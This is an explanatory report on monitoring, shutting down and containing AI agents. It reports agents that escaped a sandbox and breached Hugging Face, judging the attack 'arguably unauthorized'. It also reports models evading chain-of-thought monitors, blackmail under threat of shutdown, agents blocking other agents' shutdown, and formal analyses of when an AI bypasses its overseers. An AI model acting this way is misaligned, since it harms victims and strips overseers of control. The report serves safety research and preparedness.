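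OpenAI has also replayed its records of the July incident through the new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to intervene, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. That is plausible, since 30 hours allows for even a slow response. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. A failure that engineers have already studied is also easier to detect than one they have never seen.

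### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it also pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

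Under the second limit, staff pause the agent if they are still unsure about an alert. If they needed proof of a failure before they could stop anything, an ambiguous alert could stay open for hours while the agent carried on. Pausing when unsure suits only rare and severe alerts. Spending half an hour on each of the 1,009 alerts in the earlier example would take about 500 hours, and staff would pause a great deal of harmless work whenever they ran out of time.

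The limits also don't guarantee that a failure will be stopped within an hour of starting, because they apply only from when the monitoring system detects it. With checks every 30 minutes, a failure could go undetected for 30 minutes, then continue for another 30 before the notification and 30 more before the pause, for a total of 90 minutes.

Agents can do a lot in that time. According to OpenAI's timeline, its agents first extracted internal settings from a Hugging Face server at 04.38 on 11 July, and by 05.04 they had posted live credentials for the company's systems on a shared message board. A response 90 minutes after the original escape would have come early enough to prevent this, but one 90 minutes after the theft would have come too late.

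OpenAI therefore plans to automate some of these decisions. It is building a system that ends an evaluation if the staff it pages do not respond within a short period. In a letter to two members of Congress on 2 September, OpenAI said its engineers were developing automated shutdown, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). The Next Web (2026) describes the plan as a set of tiered responses that would eventually include fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

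Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that by November OpenAI's monitoring systems could send a stop request to a central service called Control Room, which ends a research job's model output within 35 seconds. Once a job can be stopped that quickly, nearly all the delay comes from detecting the failure and deciding to act.

Whether an automatic stop is worthwhile depends on the false-alarm rate and on how much harm a needless stop does. With 9 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, stopping every flagged run would interrupt about 111 harmless runs for each dangerous one. If a needless stop wastes £50 of computing, automatic stops are worthwhile when a dangerous run would cause more than about £5,600 of harm. That is a low threshold for research on hacking agents. The threshold would be much higher for an agent that schedules hospital deliveries, because a needless stop could itself hurt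 someone.

### The case for reading a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads this text may detect what an agent intends to do before it acts. During the July incident, one agent wrote that its attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but that its goal was the solution to its task. A log of commands would have shown the attack, but not that the agent had recognised it might be unauthorised.

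The main argument for relying on a model's chain of thought is that models need it for difficult work, much as people need paper for long division. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can use the chain of thought to tell that a model is taking dangerous actions. This requires that when a harmful action depends on reasoning, the incriminating part appears in a form the monitor can read. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, which means the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. A chain of thought might omit most of how a model chose its words and still be useful, as long as it mentions the plan to trick the user into handing over a password.

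In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called chain-of-thought monitoring "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The 41 authors included researchers from three competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Later work has given more reasons to think the opportunity is fragile.

### How far can a monitor rely on it?

Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic and others have found that a model's chain of thought does not always accurately describe its motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions this way.

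Monitoring may also fail when a model needs to write its reasoning down. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of necessity and tests the lowest three by intervening in the chain of thought on hard prediction tasks. Monitoring failed in some cases at all three levels. As a hypothetical example, an agent might need written arithmetic to add up an invoice but leave out why it chose a particular bank account. These results weaken the long-division argument, but they leave open whether monitoring is safer when the reasoning is necessary in the strongest sense.

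Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) presents evidence that poorly specified rewards have this effect. A model whose written reasoning affects its score may also learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as before. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally graded written reasoning in some training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability.

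In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which documents the model's safety tests, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial" fall in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what appears there. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

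OpenAI tested Astra both with and without an incentive to evade its monitors. The model sometimes escaped detection when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra drew fewer flags than Sol in the coding simulation, which suggests that it may misbehave less often, but it may also be harder to catch when it does. A developer that looked only at the number of alerts could conclude that a model was misbehaving less when it had only become harder to catch.

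Astra's design has added to the concern because it reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each word. Several experts told Fortune (2026) in September that they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. If competitors take the technique further, later models could reason in ways that people cannot read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

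*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work and proposes an indicator for each that developers could disclose, so that outsiders can see where monitoring has begun to fail. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the system card, predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job within a year. This is a forecast, and OpenAI says that preserving monitorability is a core goal of its research. But it is risky for a response plan to depend on chains of thought when they may become less informative with the next model. Monitors that have to rely on actions alone will also tend to raise the alarm later, because a plan usually appears in the chain of thought before the model acts on it.

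### Private conversations and open weights

A developer that monitors its customers has to process things they may not want anyone to read, such as medical questions and trade secrets. In the base-rate example, reviewers who read all 1,009 flagged transcripts would see about 1,000 from runs in which nothing dangerous had happened. The second filter cuts that number to 50, which protects privacy as well as saving time. Deciding how long to keep logs is harder. Someone investigating a fraud that took three months to emerge would want three months of records, but a hospital might refuse to use a service that kept them for even a day. Monitoring is easier to justify in the developer's own research, where agents mostly work on artificial tasks.

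When a model's weights are open, its developer usually can't see how copies are used. Whoever runs a copy can log its activity, but a criminal has no reason to report himself, and a small business may have nobody to read the alerts. If the copy runs on rented computers, the cloud provider might notice suspicious network or account activity. Otherwise, detection depends on the victims. OpenAI could use its internal records to work out what had happened in the July break-in, but the victim of an attack by a privately run open model may never learn which model was used or who was running it. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to be about as capable as its July agents soon.

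## What does it take to shut down an AI system?

A single command is seldom enough to stop an AI system. A large system runs on many computers, uses many accounts and passes work to other companies' software, and each of these needs its own control. Even a complete stop doesn't undo what the system has already done.

### Eight levels of shutdown

An operator can stop anything from a single task to every use of a model. Only whoever holds the model's weights can carry out the last three levels of shutdown in the table.

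| Level | What it stops | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| End one run | The agent's next decision | Programs it has started, payments it has sent, other runs |
| Revoke credentials | New logins and new payments through those accounts | Sessions already open, and accounts nobody knew the agent could use |
| Cut network access | Contact with other computers | Work on the agent's own machine, and requests that other computers have accepted |
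| Disable a feature or user group | One ability, or one set of customers | The model's other abilities and customers |
| Roll back | The faulty version | An older version with faults of its own |
| Stop all serving | Every customer's use of the hosted model | The developer's internal copies, and copies on other people's computers |
| Stop training | Further changes to the model, and its use of tools during training | Saved copies, and earlier models already in use |
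| Lock the weights | New copies and restarts from the locked files | Copies already running, stolen or published |

### Stopping one agent

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. Ending the run stops this loop, but a program the agent started earlier may keep running. An opinion article in Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. When the manager stopped the invoice agent at 9.45, the agent had already sent five payments. He would also have had to look for any it had scheduled for the afternoon.

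Revoking credentials means cancelling the passwords, keys and permissions that let an agent into other systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, with short lifetimes where possible. If the invoice agent has its own identity, the company can cut it off without locking out the clerks. Short lifetimes help because some systems accept a token, a temporary digital pass, until it expires, even after someone has cancelled the account behind it. At one forged invoice every ten minutes, a token with an hour left could allow six more payments, or £24,000, compared with one at most for a token with five minutes left.

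The third level cuts the agent's network access. A typical agent needs one connection to the outside world and another to the computers that run its model. Blocking the first stops the agent from reaching the bank, and blocking the second stops it from getting further decisions from the model. The NCSC says that an emergency stop may have to cut both, because ending the agent's process may not be enough. It also advises keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the computers that run the model separate where possible, which makes it easier to cut one connection without the others. Engineers should keep a separate route for the logs, or they won't be able to see what the agent is doing after they disconnect it.

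As a general rule, the NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. The NCSC also recommends making it easy for outsiders to trace an agent's activity to its operator. A bank that sees strange payments could then call the right company or block the agent.

How hard an agent is to stop depends partly on how much freedom its operator gives it. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, summarises three options in the NCSC's guidance: the agent can suggest actions for a person to carry out, act with a person approving each step, or act alone. If a person has to approve each payment, the operator can stop new payments by withholding approval. An agent that acts alone needs a separate stop command. The software company Kiteworks surveyed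 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks sells data-security products and so benefits from a high figure, but even half that share would be worrying.

### Stopping a service or a training run

Disabling one feature can be a good compromise. If the invoice agent loses the ability to pay but can still read and sort the mail, the clerks can continue much of their work. Disabling access for one group of users is harder, because the developer has to know who belongs to it. For this reason, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone in June 2026, although the US government had barred only foreign nationals.

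Rolling back to an older model keeps the service running but takes time, about a day in the case of GPT-4o. It may also not be enough for an agent that keeps notes between tasks. If a forged email has led the agent to record a fraudulent bank account as genuine, the older model could read that note and pay the account. Engineers would also have to restore an earlier version of the notes.

When a developer stops serving a hosted model, customers can no longer use it, but the developer may still be using it internally. Switching off ChatGPT, for example, would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

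Developers can resume a training run after stopping it because they regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. If they save a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop loses at most an hour of training. Idle equipment is the larger cost. At £2 an hour each, 100,000 chips would cost £4.8 million a day. When the model uses tools during training, engineers must also end whatever its agents have started, because programs on other machines can keep running after the training run stops.

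To lock the weights, the developer blocks every way for staff or software to load them, for instance by encrypting the files and withholding the key. Copies already running are in the chips' memory, so someone has to stop them separately. Deleting the files would be more drastic and usually unwise, since investigators may need the model to find out what went wrong. Neither locking nor deletion affects copies already stolen.

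The operator also needs a plan for restarting. The Gulf News article recommends first checking unfinished transactions, correcting records and finding scheduled work, because restarting too early could let the same problem continue.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it could not stop a faulty program quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the facts in an October 2013 order. The program was ordinary software, but an AI agent with access to a trading account could fail in much the same way.

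In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages on the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders activated the old function. Power Peg no longer had a working count of the shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders.

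Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system went on trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

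The loss works out at about $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, disconnecting the servers after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. Real trading losses are less regular, and Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought, but most of the damage was avoidable. Knight had no procedures for such an emergency, and its staff tried to diagnose the fault before stopping the trading, although they could have disconnected the servers without knowing the cause.

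Knight also missed a warning. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.

### Backup systems and copies elsewhere

A large AI service is harder to shut down than one running on eight servers, which a company could unplug. Large services run in data centres around the world, with backup systems that keep work going when something breaks (The Indian Express, 2026). If one site fails, traffic moves to another. Management software also usually replaces any copy of a model that stops, so new copies may keep appearing if an engineer stops them one at a time. The operator needs a command that sets the number of copies to zero at every site, and must test that the command reaches the backups and any other company's cloud that offers the model.

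The Indian Express reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical. This is a fair judgement of a single switch for all AI. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and physical networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Open weights make this practically impossible because nobody has a list of the copies. A switch for one developer's hosted model is much more feasible, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

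Some experts have suggested building a shutdown switch into the chips that run AI models, according to The Indian Express. Such a switch might stop copies of a model that the developer cannot reach. But adding it could take years, since chip designers would have to do so without reducing performance, and chips already in use would not have it.

### Customers who depend on the model

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that shutting down an AI system too readily could disrupt workflows overnight and cause economic harm. Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to be at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both men sell security products, but the concern is reasonable, since a hospital that uses a model to schedule deliveries may have nobody left who knows how to do it by hand.

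Suppose 10,000 companies each lose £500 for every hour that a model is shut down. A 24-hour shutdown would cost them £120 million in total. If half of them had a fallback, such as a second supplier or trained clerks, that cut their losses by 80%, the total would fall to £72 million. Fallbacks would also make it easier to decide on a shutdown, because a developer that expects less harm from one can act on weaker evidence. ITPro's experts recommend that companies list the processes that rely on AI, prepare fallbacks for the important ones and avoid depending on one provider where they can.

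### A switch that attackers could seize

A switch that can stop a widely used service is also an attractive target. An attacker who seized it could cut off hospitals and banks, or threaten to do so unless paid. The Indian Express reports similar worries about kill switches in smartphones and web infrastructure.

One defence is to require two people to approve a full shutdown, so that one stolen password is not enough. This makes an emergency stop slower and less certain. Suppose each authorised person has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, independently of the others. If only two people hold the authority, the chance that both answer is 81%. With four people on call, the chance that at least two answer is 99.6%, though an attacker also has more accounts to try. The operator can reserve this rule for the broadest shutdowns and let any engineer on duty end a single run, since an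 attacker would gain little from stopping one run.

### Why an agent might resist shutdown

The AI system itself may also obstruct a shutdown. Suppose an agent's goal is to pay as many invoices as possible by Friday. If someone stops it on Wednesday, it will pay fewer, so an agent that plans ahead well enough has a reason to avoid being stopped, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces this argument to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who described self-preservation as a subgoal that helps with almost any other goal. The paper also notes the opposing view that an AI has no reason to resist unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself.

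Experiments have since made that opposing view harder to defend. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic published research in 2025 in which its best model at the time was willing to use blackmail and deception when its self-preservation was threatened. The test doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues tried to design a goal that would make an agent behave this way. It is hard to choose how much the agent should value being off. Suppose finishing its work is worth 10 to the agent. If shutdown is worth less than 10, the agent gains by disabling the switch, and if it is worth more, the agent gains by getting someone to press the switch, perhaps by misbehaving.

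The designer could try to make the two exactly equal, so that the agent is indifferent. It then has no reason to resist or provoke a shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working, so it would not report a broken wire. Indifference is also fragile. If disabling the switch saved even a little computing time, the agent would have a reason to disable it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the difficulty more precise in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He proved that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the switch being pressed, even when they have to give up something of value to do so. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. For example, suppose an agent gets 1 unit of value for each day it works. If each day counts half as much as the day before, all its future work is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 units. If each day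 counts 99% as much, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 units, so the agent would give up far more to stay on. Developers who want agents to carry out long projects need them to be patient.

Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. This differs from indifference, which a small bonus to either option would turn into a preference. Someone who cannot rank a career in law against one in music is unlikely to choose law because it pays £100 more. Similarly, an agent that lacked a preference would not disable the switch for a small gain. In 2024, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds towards this behaviour. Frontier agents work in much more complicated settings, so those results are preliminary.

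### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled a robot whose goal is to do whatever is good for a human, but which is uncertain what that is. In their game, the robot can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. A faultless human would allow it when it is good and block it when it is bad. The robot's choices then have these expected values:

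Act at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switch off = 0

Defer to a faultless human = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, deferring to them is never worse than the alternatives, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

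Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. He allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*:

Defer = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This falls to zero when *e* = 6/14, or about 0.43. If the human errs more often than that, the robot should switch itself off. It should never bypass him, because acting at once is still worth −2. That changes if the robot is more confident that the action is good:

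| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Error rate above which deferring stops paying | What the robot then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Bypasses the human |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Bypasses the human |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% | Bypasses the human |

A robot that is certain will bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake. This is sometimes sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But bypassing people is dangerous if the robot is certain and wrong.

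The designer can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is more willing to defer but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

### What the game leaves out

In the example, the human is equally likely to make either kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people err less when more is at stake. Deferring is worth about 3.4 if the human wrongly stops 27% of good actions but allows only 12% of bad ones, compared with 2.2 if he gets 27% of both wrong. The game also assumes that waiting loses nothing. If the delay from asking the human lost 1 unit of value, the threshold in the first case would fall from 43% to 36%.

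*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original paper on the game makes typically unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors. It works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics. In this more general analysis, a robot may still do better by bypassing the human.

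The human may also know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models this case and finds that a robot may avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. For example, an agent that has read 10,000 invoices may know that a strange-looking payment is genuine, but a manager who sees only a summary would block it. This worry seems likely to grow as agents handle more information than their supervisors can read.

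Other critics argue that the robot's willingness to defer may be temporary. An essay on the website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned all it can about what people want, it learns nothing new from their decision to switch it off, and it will follow its own estimate. In the table, the robot moves down the rows as it gains confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information, but a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

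If the designers have described the possible goals wrongly, the robot could become confident in a goal that nobody holds. Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that such errors can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. He suggested relying on a small, checked component for shutdown, because it is easier to verify than all of the robot's beliefs about human values.

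This seems the most practical of the criticisms. The game gives a good reason to want AI systems that are unsure of their goals. But developers don't write an explicit list of possible human goals, with probabilities, into today's language models, so they can't rely on the theorem to ensure that an agent accepts shutdown.

### When one agent can stop another

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) shows formally that agents that would each accept shutdown alone can resist it as a group when they respond to one another's choices. According to Financial Express, a September 2026 study by Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models in artificial settings and found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

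It is therefore safer to keep the stop command out of the agents' reach. If the invoice agent can change the settings of the program that stops it, or if a second agent is responsible for stopping it, the company is relying on the agents' cooperation. The NCSC advises against relying only on safeguards built into a model, and warns that agents may find weaknesses in the technical controls around them. A manager can cancel the agent's bank credentials without its cooperation by using a separate system and an account that no agent can use.

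## What goes into an emergency plan, and who may order a shutdown?

An emergency plan specifies what evidence will trigger a response, who may order it and how customers will cope. The developer usually makes these decisions alone, because few governments have clear legal power to stop a running AI system.

### Five kinds of correction

O'Brien and colleagues sort the measures a developer can take after release into five kinds. They call all of them "deployment corrections".

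| Correction | Example | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some accounts, or serve only an approved list | Misuse by people the developer can identify |
| Limit the frequency of use | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Harm that depends on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation |
| Restrict a capability or feature | Filter out text that looks like malware or a virus genome | One dangerous kind of output |
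| Restrict a use | Forbid high-stakes applications, or stop the model browsing the web | Settings in which an error could do great harm |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power or destroy it | Dangers that narrower measures cannot contain |

A developer can combine these measures, for example by continuing to serve hospitals on an approved list while everyone else loses access. A company whose only tool is a full shutdown will probably hesitate to use it, especially once many customers depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but neither had been available long enough for other businesses to rely on it.

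### One emergency from warning to restart

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four phases adapted from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. They illustrate these with invented cases. In one, Company C has sold access to a powerful model for six months, and its filters have prevented misuse. Then the weights of another company's model leak. People use the leaked model to write prompts that defeat Company C's filters, and Company C's model starts giving out dangerous information, including a method for making airborne rabies.

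The company already has filters, automated monitoring and a security operations centre (a team that typically works around the clock). To prepare for an emergency, it also needs to know which customers run safety-critical services and what each will use if the model becomes unavailable.

**Monitoring and analysis.** The monitors show a jump in attempts to get past the filters. At almost the same time, users on Twitter describe how they succeeded. The security team alerts the company's chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting.

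**Execution.** Software has already removed the users it caught. Managers withdraw the model from everyone rather than keep it available to approved customers, because the leaked model is good enough at hacking that attackers could use it to take over those customers' accounts. Staff help safety-critical customers first, moving them to weaker systems or human operators. They also warn government agencies and competitors, whose models may have the same weakness.

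**Recovery and follow-up.** The company obtains the leaked model and uses it to train better detection systems. It restores service after testing the repair, and may ask outsiders to certify the results.

The danger came from a competitor's leak. Company C's own model had not changed, so a plan that covered only faults in that model would not have applied to this emergency.

In another of their cases, a milder correction is enough. People use a model's agents to destabilise a small country's government, and the developer caps the number of prompts per hour. Approved customers such as emergency services are exempt, and the cap stays in place for several months while the developer identifies the culprits.

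### Choosing a trigger

A trigger is the evidence that starts a response. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone using a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Evidence of this would lead to an emergency meeting, after which only safety-critical customers would keep the model and everyone else would get the previous version.

Triggers for loss of control are less developed. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. A trigger therefore has to be something staff can observe early. For example, "the agent has contacted a computer outside its permitted network" would work much better than "people have lost control of the agent", because staff could spend hours disagreeing about whether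 the second had happened.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line gets more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on its development or release. Official Chinese guidelines sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

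China's emergency system also has four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to make if-then commitments based on capability thresholds. They place these commitments in the first two phases and compare them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A developer that followed their advice would still need a plan for responding and rebuilding.

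### Who may stop the system, and who may restart it?

A plan has to divide decisions between software and people. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic action where harm would be immediate and irreversible. A filter, for example, should block instructions for a new pathogen without waiting for approval, because the harm can't be undone once the user has the text. People are better at handling unclear cases and judging when to hold back, as when security staff leave an intruder alone for a while to learn who he is and what he wants.

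The plan must also name the people who may order a stop. At Toyota, any worker on the production line can pull a cord to halt it. Amazon lets customer-service staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. Giving front-line staff this power works well for stops that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as ending one agent's run. A full withdrawal needs approval from more senior people, so the plan should name deputies in case they are asleep or travelling.

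Restarting should usually require more evidence than stopping. O'Brien and colleagues point to the COVID-19 trials that drug companies paused after a participant fell ill. In such cases, an independent safety board investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review its advice. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. This was slow, but it meant the company did not decide alone whether its product was safe.

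### Fallbacks, contacts and drills

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers' contracts with customers include fallback services and the developer's right to restrict the model. Customers then know that access may stop and have a reason to prepare. When a fallback is not good enough, as with a decision to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be wiser to limit AI's role from the start.

Contacts matter because the first person to notice an emergency may not have the power to act. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which worried employees at an AI company want to warn the US government but don't know whom to call. They propose a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and a clearer division of responsibility among federal agencies. They also recommend regular drills, after which officials would fix any weaknesses in the plan.

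The company with the invoice agent could fit its whole plan on one page:

| Part of the plan | What the company decides beforehand |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A second payment within an hour to a bank account it has never used before |
| Decision rights | Any clerk may stop the agent, but only the finance director may restart it |
| Fallback | Two clerks can pay urgent invoices by hand |
| Contacts | Day and night numbers for the bank's fraud desk and the agent's supplier |
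| Drill | Every three months, a manager submits a fake forged invoice and times how long the staff take to stop the agent |

In the original example, the agent paid out £20,000 before the manager stopped it. Under this plan, the alert would come with the second payment at 9.10. If a clerk stopped the agent by 9.15, the company would have paid out £8,000.

### Making drastic containment survivable

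Company plans assume that the developer can still stop its own model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers catastrophes in which people could regain control only by accepting extreme losses, and divides them into accidental and adversarial incidents. An accidental incident might involve many agents competing for money or electricity faster than people can intervene, while in an adversarial one an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it.

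He recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic stops that people can quickly reset, like those that pause stock markets. For adversaries, he recommends a planned series of increasingly harsh measures, each of which someone must authorise. Both responses come in three classes of severity.

| Class | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, and other AI systems as countermeasures |
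| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, and division of the national network | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power, coordinated between countries |
| 2 | Shutdowns in several countries, and cuts to connections across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects, to prevent an even worse outcome |

After containing an adversarial system, responders would have to remove the threat before restoring power or networks. Otherwise, a dormant copy on a forgotten device could restart the emergency.

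Choosing between the two approaches requires knowing what kind of incident has begun, but Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection or verification. A runaway accident and a hostile system may look alike in the first hour. Starting with circuit breakers seems sensible in either case, since people can reset them if tripping them was a mistake. Circuit breakers would help much less in another of his accidental cases, in which people have become so dependent on AI that they have lost basic skills, because switching off the AI would remove something they can't do without.

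His most useful idea is to spend money on making a shutdown less harmful. Suppose an alarm has probability *p* of being real. A shutdown would avert harm *L* if it is, and would itself cause harm *C* in any case. If the shutdown works, it is worthwhile when:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If cutting off a country's data centres would cause £5 billion of harm and could avert £50 billion, officials should act once they think the alarm is more than 10% likely to be real. If better backups reduced the harm of the shutdown to £1 billion, that threshold would fall to 2%, and officials could act before the AI system had spread as far.

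Gruetzemacher prioritizes food supplies, medicines and spare power capacity. He considers investing in these politically easier than slowing AI development. This is plausible because they would also help in a war or a natural disaster, though providing them for a whole country would be expensive.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require large developers to be able to stop their models and would let the government order a shutdown. It would apply to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. It would cover a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through an API or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

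Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider a graduated approach, which could begin with slowing the model or disabling one ability and end with a full shutdown or a return to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

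The government could give orders only after a "covered incident". Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. A company that received one would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, and the government would verify its compliance.

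A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That gives investigators time to establish some facts, but it is far too long for the report to help stop a fast-moving failure.

Breaking the law could bring a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency-order provisions. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to ignore an order. But a company that earns $50 billion a year takes in $20 million in about three and a half hours, and might find it cheaper to pay the penalty while it fought the order.

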